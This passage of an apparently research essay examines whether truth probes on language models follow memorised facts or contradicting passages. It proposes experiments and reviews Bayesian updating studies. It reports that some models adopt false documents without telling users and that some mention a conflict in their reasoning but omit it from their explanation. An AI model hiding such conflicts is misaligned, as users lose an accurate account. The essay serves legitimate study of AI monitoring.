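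These figures assume that the questions are independent. PopQA can include questions about the director, producer and composer of the same film, and a model that can answer one can probably answer the others. With m questions per subject and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For three questions per film and a correlation of 0.4, this factor is 1.8, which raises the requirement from 95 questions to 171, or about 57 films.

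Testing whether confidence matters more for popular facts than for obscure ones requires an extra term in the regression and more data. Detecting a 20-point difference between the two effects would take about 200 independent questions in each of the four groups.

Obscure facts that the model knows will be the hardest to find. A model that answered 16% of PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions correctly, like the open 20-billion-parameter model tested in 2022, would supply 640 questions before any check for consistency or guessing. If half passed those checks and divided evenly by confidence, each obscure group would have 160. Researchers could give every question a held-out score by fitting a probe on one half of the questions, testing it on the other, then swapping the halves. This many questions would be enough for the basic comparison, but not for the four-way one. A newer model that recalls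 more obscure facts would supply more.

### Comparing the readout with the model's answer

Researchers should also record the model's own answer to every prompt, including when it gives neither the remembered answer nor the passage's. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that models mostly adopted the passage's answer, but those that pointed out the conflict to the user were much more likely to keep their own. Gemini and two open models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. It is therefore worth recording separately whether the model mentions the conflict.

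A readout could show a split only because it detects the answer the model is about to give. To test this, researchers can keep the question and passage the same but tell the model to answer from the passage in one version and from its own knowledge in the other. Changing the instruction this way reversed many of the answers in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. If the readout's results reverse along with the answers, it is probably tracking the upcoming answer. If they stay the same, the split does not depend on that answer.

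The next table shows which source the readout should usually agree with under each hypothesis. The last four columns are for contradicting passages, and "chance" means the readout agrees with the remembered answer about half the time.

| Hypothesis | No passage | Popular, sure | Popular, unsure | Obscure, sure | Obscure, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always memory | Memory | Memory | Memory | Memory | Memory |
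| Always passage | Chance | Passage | Passage | Passage | Passage |
| Split by popularity | Memory | Memory | Memory | Passage | Passage |
| Split by confidence | Memory | Memory | Passage | Memory | Passage |
| Detects memory only on popular facts | Memory if popular, otherwise chance | Memory | Memory | Chance | Chance |
| Tracks the coming answer | Memory | Same as reply | Same as reply | Same as reply | Same as reply |
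| Tracks an unrelated feature | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |

Only the two middle groups, popular facts with low model confidence and obscure facts with high model confidence, can distinguish a split by popularity from a split by confidence. The prompts without a passage show whether the readout detected any memory of the obscure facts.

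## What would a split mean for interpreting these readouts?

The meaning of a split depends on its cause. The model may have weighed the passage against its memory and revised its belief only where its confidence was low, in which case the readout gives its current belief. The readout may instead only predict the model's next answer. Or it may follow the strongest signal in the activations, whether or not that signal relates to truth. Any of these could produce the memory answer for *The Dark Knight* and the passage answer for *Supercock*.

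### A split as reasonable belief updating

Suppose a model puts the odds at 99 to 1 that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* and not David Fincher. It then reads a passage naming Fincher. If such a passage is ten times as likely to appear when Fincher is the director as when Nolan is, Bayes' rule divides the odds by 10:

odds after the passage = odds before it / strength of the passage

The odds are now 9.9 to 1, so the model should still favor Nolan, with a probability of 91%. For *Supercock*, suppose the odds start at only 2 to 1 for Gus Trikonis. An equally strong passage naming David Nutter changes them to 1 to 5, so the model should favor Nutter, with a probability of 83%. A readout of the model's belief given everything in the prompt would therefore split, following memory in the first case and context in the second, even if it worked correctly.

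If this explanation is right, the switch between context and memory should depend on the model's confidence, not the film's fame. When a passage favors its claim by 10 to 1, memory should win whenever the model's prior confidence is above about 91%, even for an obscure film. Fame could still matter indirectly, because a model that has learned a lot about Nolan has more evidence against a passage that credits his film to someone else. A fair test therefore needs to match famous and obscure films on both the model's prior confidence and the credibility of the passage.

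The readout should also move with the passage's reliability. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested whether models' answers depend on the reliability of a hint's source. They added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option questions and sampled hundreds of answers from three small models (2 to 3 billion parameters). In one result that fits Bayes' rule well, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about the same average amount whether the model had initially given that answer a probability of 10% or 90%.

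The test of reliability went much worse. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should change the log-odds by

ln[3r / (1 − r)]

The shift should be zero when r is 25%, and negative below that, because a source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models even moved toward the suggested answer when the prompt described a source that was never right. A hint from such a source rules out the suggested answer, so it should count against that answer more than a professor's opinion that "the answer is not (X)". Yet the professor's opinion made the models less likely to choose X, which suggests that they responded more to the wording than to what the hint implied.

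Larger models had a similar weakness. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different number. How much a model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When the researchers first asked models to rate the site's reliability, the change had a correlation of 0.46 with those ratings. The models could take a source's quality into account but mostly didn't unless prompted.

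Models may also give their memory too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, estimated how much of a model's prior log-odds remains after it reads new evidence. Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1, but the nine models they tested had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.65, it would take prior odds of about 35 to 1 to offset a passage that favors the opposite answer by 10 to 1. At 0.20, it would take odds of 100,000 to 1. A split by confidence could still occur, but memory would outweigh the passage only for the most firmly remembered facts.

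Guo and colleagues found weights close to 1. They counted final answers after the models had reasoned, while Kawada and Kellis used the probabilities of the possible answers. That may partly explain why their results differ. Neither result shows how a readout would behave, because a model could represent the evidence accurately and still answer badly. A direct test would show the model a false passage and then an equally credible correction. In the example, the odds for Nolan should fall from 99 to 9.9 and then return to 99.

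One score may not be enough to predict such changes. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content from its weight, which is how many new observations it is worth. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, an observer who started with no preference should raise the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%.

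In nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 coin tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed them one by one, and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Both prompts contain the same evidence, so an ideal observer would count all 64 tosses in each case. If readouts behave similarly, two facts with the same score before a passage could have very different scores after it, and rewriting the passage could change those scores without changing the evidence.

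### A prediction of the model's answer

On most questions, a model's answer should match its belief, so a readout of that belief would agree with a prediction of the answer. The two should differ when a user asks what a passage claims and the model has high confidence that the passage is wrong, because the answer should follow the passage and the belief readout should not.

The evidence is mixed. Tran's frozen probe followed the answer Qwen2.5-7B kept, but the CCS probes Burns and colleagues tested stayed accurate when misleading examples made the model's output worse.

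How researchers fit the probe can determine whether it detects the truth or the model's answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, fitting on varied prompts with randomly changing answer codes recovered the truth perfectly in the final layer of the main model tested. But that required labeled examples in which the truth and the model's answer disagreed. A label-free method can also use varied prompts, but it has no labels for choosing between the two patterns.

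If a readout only predicts the model's answer, it provides little information beyond the answer itself. It might show slightly earlier that the model is about to repeat a false claim, but only to a developer who already knows the claim is false.

### The strongest signal in the activations

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that label-free methods find whichever feature is most prominent. A split could therefore also arise because the memory signal is stronger than the passage signal on popular facts and weaker on obscure ones. That split would look much like belief updating, since a model probably has a stronger memory signal for facts it is confident about.

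The feature might be how likely a sentence sounds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. It also reports a direction in the activations that separated claims people believed in a past era from claims they did not, and that was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. A model can therefore have more than one signal that resembles acceptance of a claim, and a label-free method could pick up any of them.

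Three changes to the prompt would help to distinguish the explanations. The table shows what each predicts for the readout on a contradicting passage.

| Change to the prompt | Current belief | Coming answer | Strongest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source becomes much less reliable | Moves toward memory | Moves only if the reply does | May hardly change |
| The user asks what the passage claims | Stays the same | Gives the passage answer | May hardly change |
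| The same false sentence appears twice | Hardly changes | Moves only if the reply does | Moves toward the passage |

Repetition is a useful test because it can strengthen a text's influence without adding evidence. Stating a false capital twice made the Pythia models give it as their answer far more often, but that experiment did not include a readout. If a readout moved just as much while the model's reply stayed the same, the readout would be hard to defend as a measure of belief.

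### What would count as a belief?

Even an accurate readout might not measure what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with an investor who forecasts the stock market accurately by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. All the information comes from the uncle, but the forecasts aren't his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his original predictions. A probe can similarly extract information from a model in a form the model does not use.

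They also showed that CCS scores are not degrees of belief. A probe that scores the two halves of a contrast pair 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that scores them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore favors extreme scores even when the model is unsure. CCS could show that a passage had changed which answer the readout favors, but not that the odds had fallen from 99 to 9.9.

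Their other objection, which Farquhar and colleagues later proved for CCS, is that many patterns besides truth are coherent. One is whether a statement is "true and commonly believed". A model can easily learn what people commonly believe about famous subjects, but there may be no common belief about who directed *Supercock*. A readout of common belief could therefore appear to follow memory on popular facts and the passage on obscure ones, where there is little else for it to follow.

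Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude that models have no beliefs. They argued that tracking truth could help a model predict text, so whether models do it is an empirical question. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
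- *Coherence*: it is logically consistent and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Whether a split violates uniformity depends on whether the model is updating its beliefs. If it is, a high score means "the model now believes this" for both films, and the readout is uniform. If it isn't, a high score seems to mean "true according to memory" for one film and "true according to the passage" for the other, which would violate uniformity. We can't tell which interpretation is right from the split alone. The accuracy condition doesn't help either, because it covers only questions on which the model should have true beliefs, and a model misled about an obscure film may actually believe something false.

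Testing whether the model uses a probe direction is more informative. Schouten and colleagues changed a model's activations along probe directions and found that this shifted its assessment of a later, related sentence. Repeating the experiment on popular and obscure facts would show whether the model relies on the same direction for both.

A readout could also fail the Bayesian tests and still measure belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must change by Bayes' rule during a conversation, and point out that philosophers disagree about such requirements even for people. Poor updating would be evidence of poor reasoning, but it wouldn't by itself show that the model has no beliefs.

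A separate measure of what the model believes would make all of this easier to settle. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behavior alone could provide one, since a language model only produces text. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since had some success using behavior. For each case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, they used 16 prompts to ask models for a probability, a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others.

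Smolin and Wilder treat belief as a useful way to predict behavior. For highly capable models, their predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would get 50%), but they were much less accurate for weaker models. Researchers could infer a highly capable model's belief before and after it reads a passage, then check whether the readout changes with that belief. Because belief here is a tool for predicting behavior, a match would not prove that the model has beliefs in a deeper sense, though it would count against the idea that the readout merely follows a strong but irrelevant signal.

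They also found that a model's beliefs changed as it reasoned, so it can matter whether a belief belongs to the model in general or to one conversation. On this view, a readout can follow memory when the prompt has no passage, follow the passage when there is one, and match the model's belief both times.

### Can a true/false score express a conflict?

A single score can't show that memory and the passage disagree. If memory favors Trikonis by 10 to 1 and the passage favors Nutter by 10 to 1, each man gets a probability of 50%. A model with no passage and no knowledge of the film could also give each man 50%, so the score doesn't distinguish strong but conflicting evidence from no evidence.

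Users can't rely on the model to mention the disagreement either. *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, a November 2026 study, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, with documents that contradicted facts the models had shown they could recall. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. The researchers call it "silent adoption" when a model follows the document without mentioning the conflict, and "flagged adoption" when it mentions the conflict but still follows the document.

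Models were also less likely to flag a conflict when the false claim was more plausible. In realistic writing tasks, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a user is least likely to catch.

A readout that still followed memory could expose when a model silently adopts a false document's claim, because the readout would disagree with the model's reply. If readouts split by fact popularity, this check would work on popular facts but fail on obscure ones, where the readout and the reply would both follow the document.

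Comparing the readout's scores with and without the passage would reveal the conflict if the score for Trikonis fell from high to low when the passage was added. This comparison needs a readout whose scores reflect degrees of confidence, which rules out raw CCS scores.

Another approach is to use more than two categories. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) combines a multiclass probe with conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error guarantees to classifications. One could add a class for conflicts between memory and context, though fitting it would probably require labeled examples.

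### Consequences for use

If readouts follow memory on popular facts and context on obscure ones, their accuracy on popular facts would be a poor guide to their accuracy on obscure ones. Suppose memory is right about 95% of popular facts and the passages are right 90% of the time. A readout that splits perfectly is then 95% accurate on popular facts and 90% accurate on obscure ones. If someone plants false passages until only half are right, its accuracy on obscure facts falls to 50%, because it classifies every false passage about them as true. A test on popular facts would still give 95%.

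People need the most help with obscure facts, because they can usually check famous ones themselves. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar problem in models' answers. Models made better use of outside claims on question sets they already answered well, with a correlation of 0.58 between their initial accuracy and how often their changes improved the answer.

On popular subjects, the readout could instead mark true passages as false when the model wrongly remembers something, such as that Obama was born in Chicago, or when a fact has changed since training, such as who holds football's World Cup.

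A split readout would still be useful to people who knew when it followed memory and when it followed context. It could help catch a planted falsehood about a popular fact before the model repeats it. For obscure facts, it could show what a document implies, which may be all someone needs to check a summary of a contract. The main risk would be treating either result as a general judgment of truth.

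The model's prior confidence could help users tell whether a readout follows memory or context. A system could measure that confidence by asking the question without the passage, and treat the readout as a check on the passage only when confidence is high. If the model updates ideally and the passage counts as 10-to-1 evidence, the cut-off would be about 91%. It would need to be higher for a model that gives its memory less weight, and developers would have to set it separately for each model and type of passage. If the split follows popularity rather than confidence, page views would be the better guide.

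High confidence would show only that the readout probably follows memory. The memory could still be wrong, as in the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted. When confidence is low, a high score for the passage's claim should not count as independent support, and the user should look for a second source.
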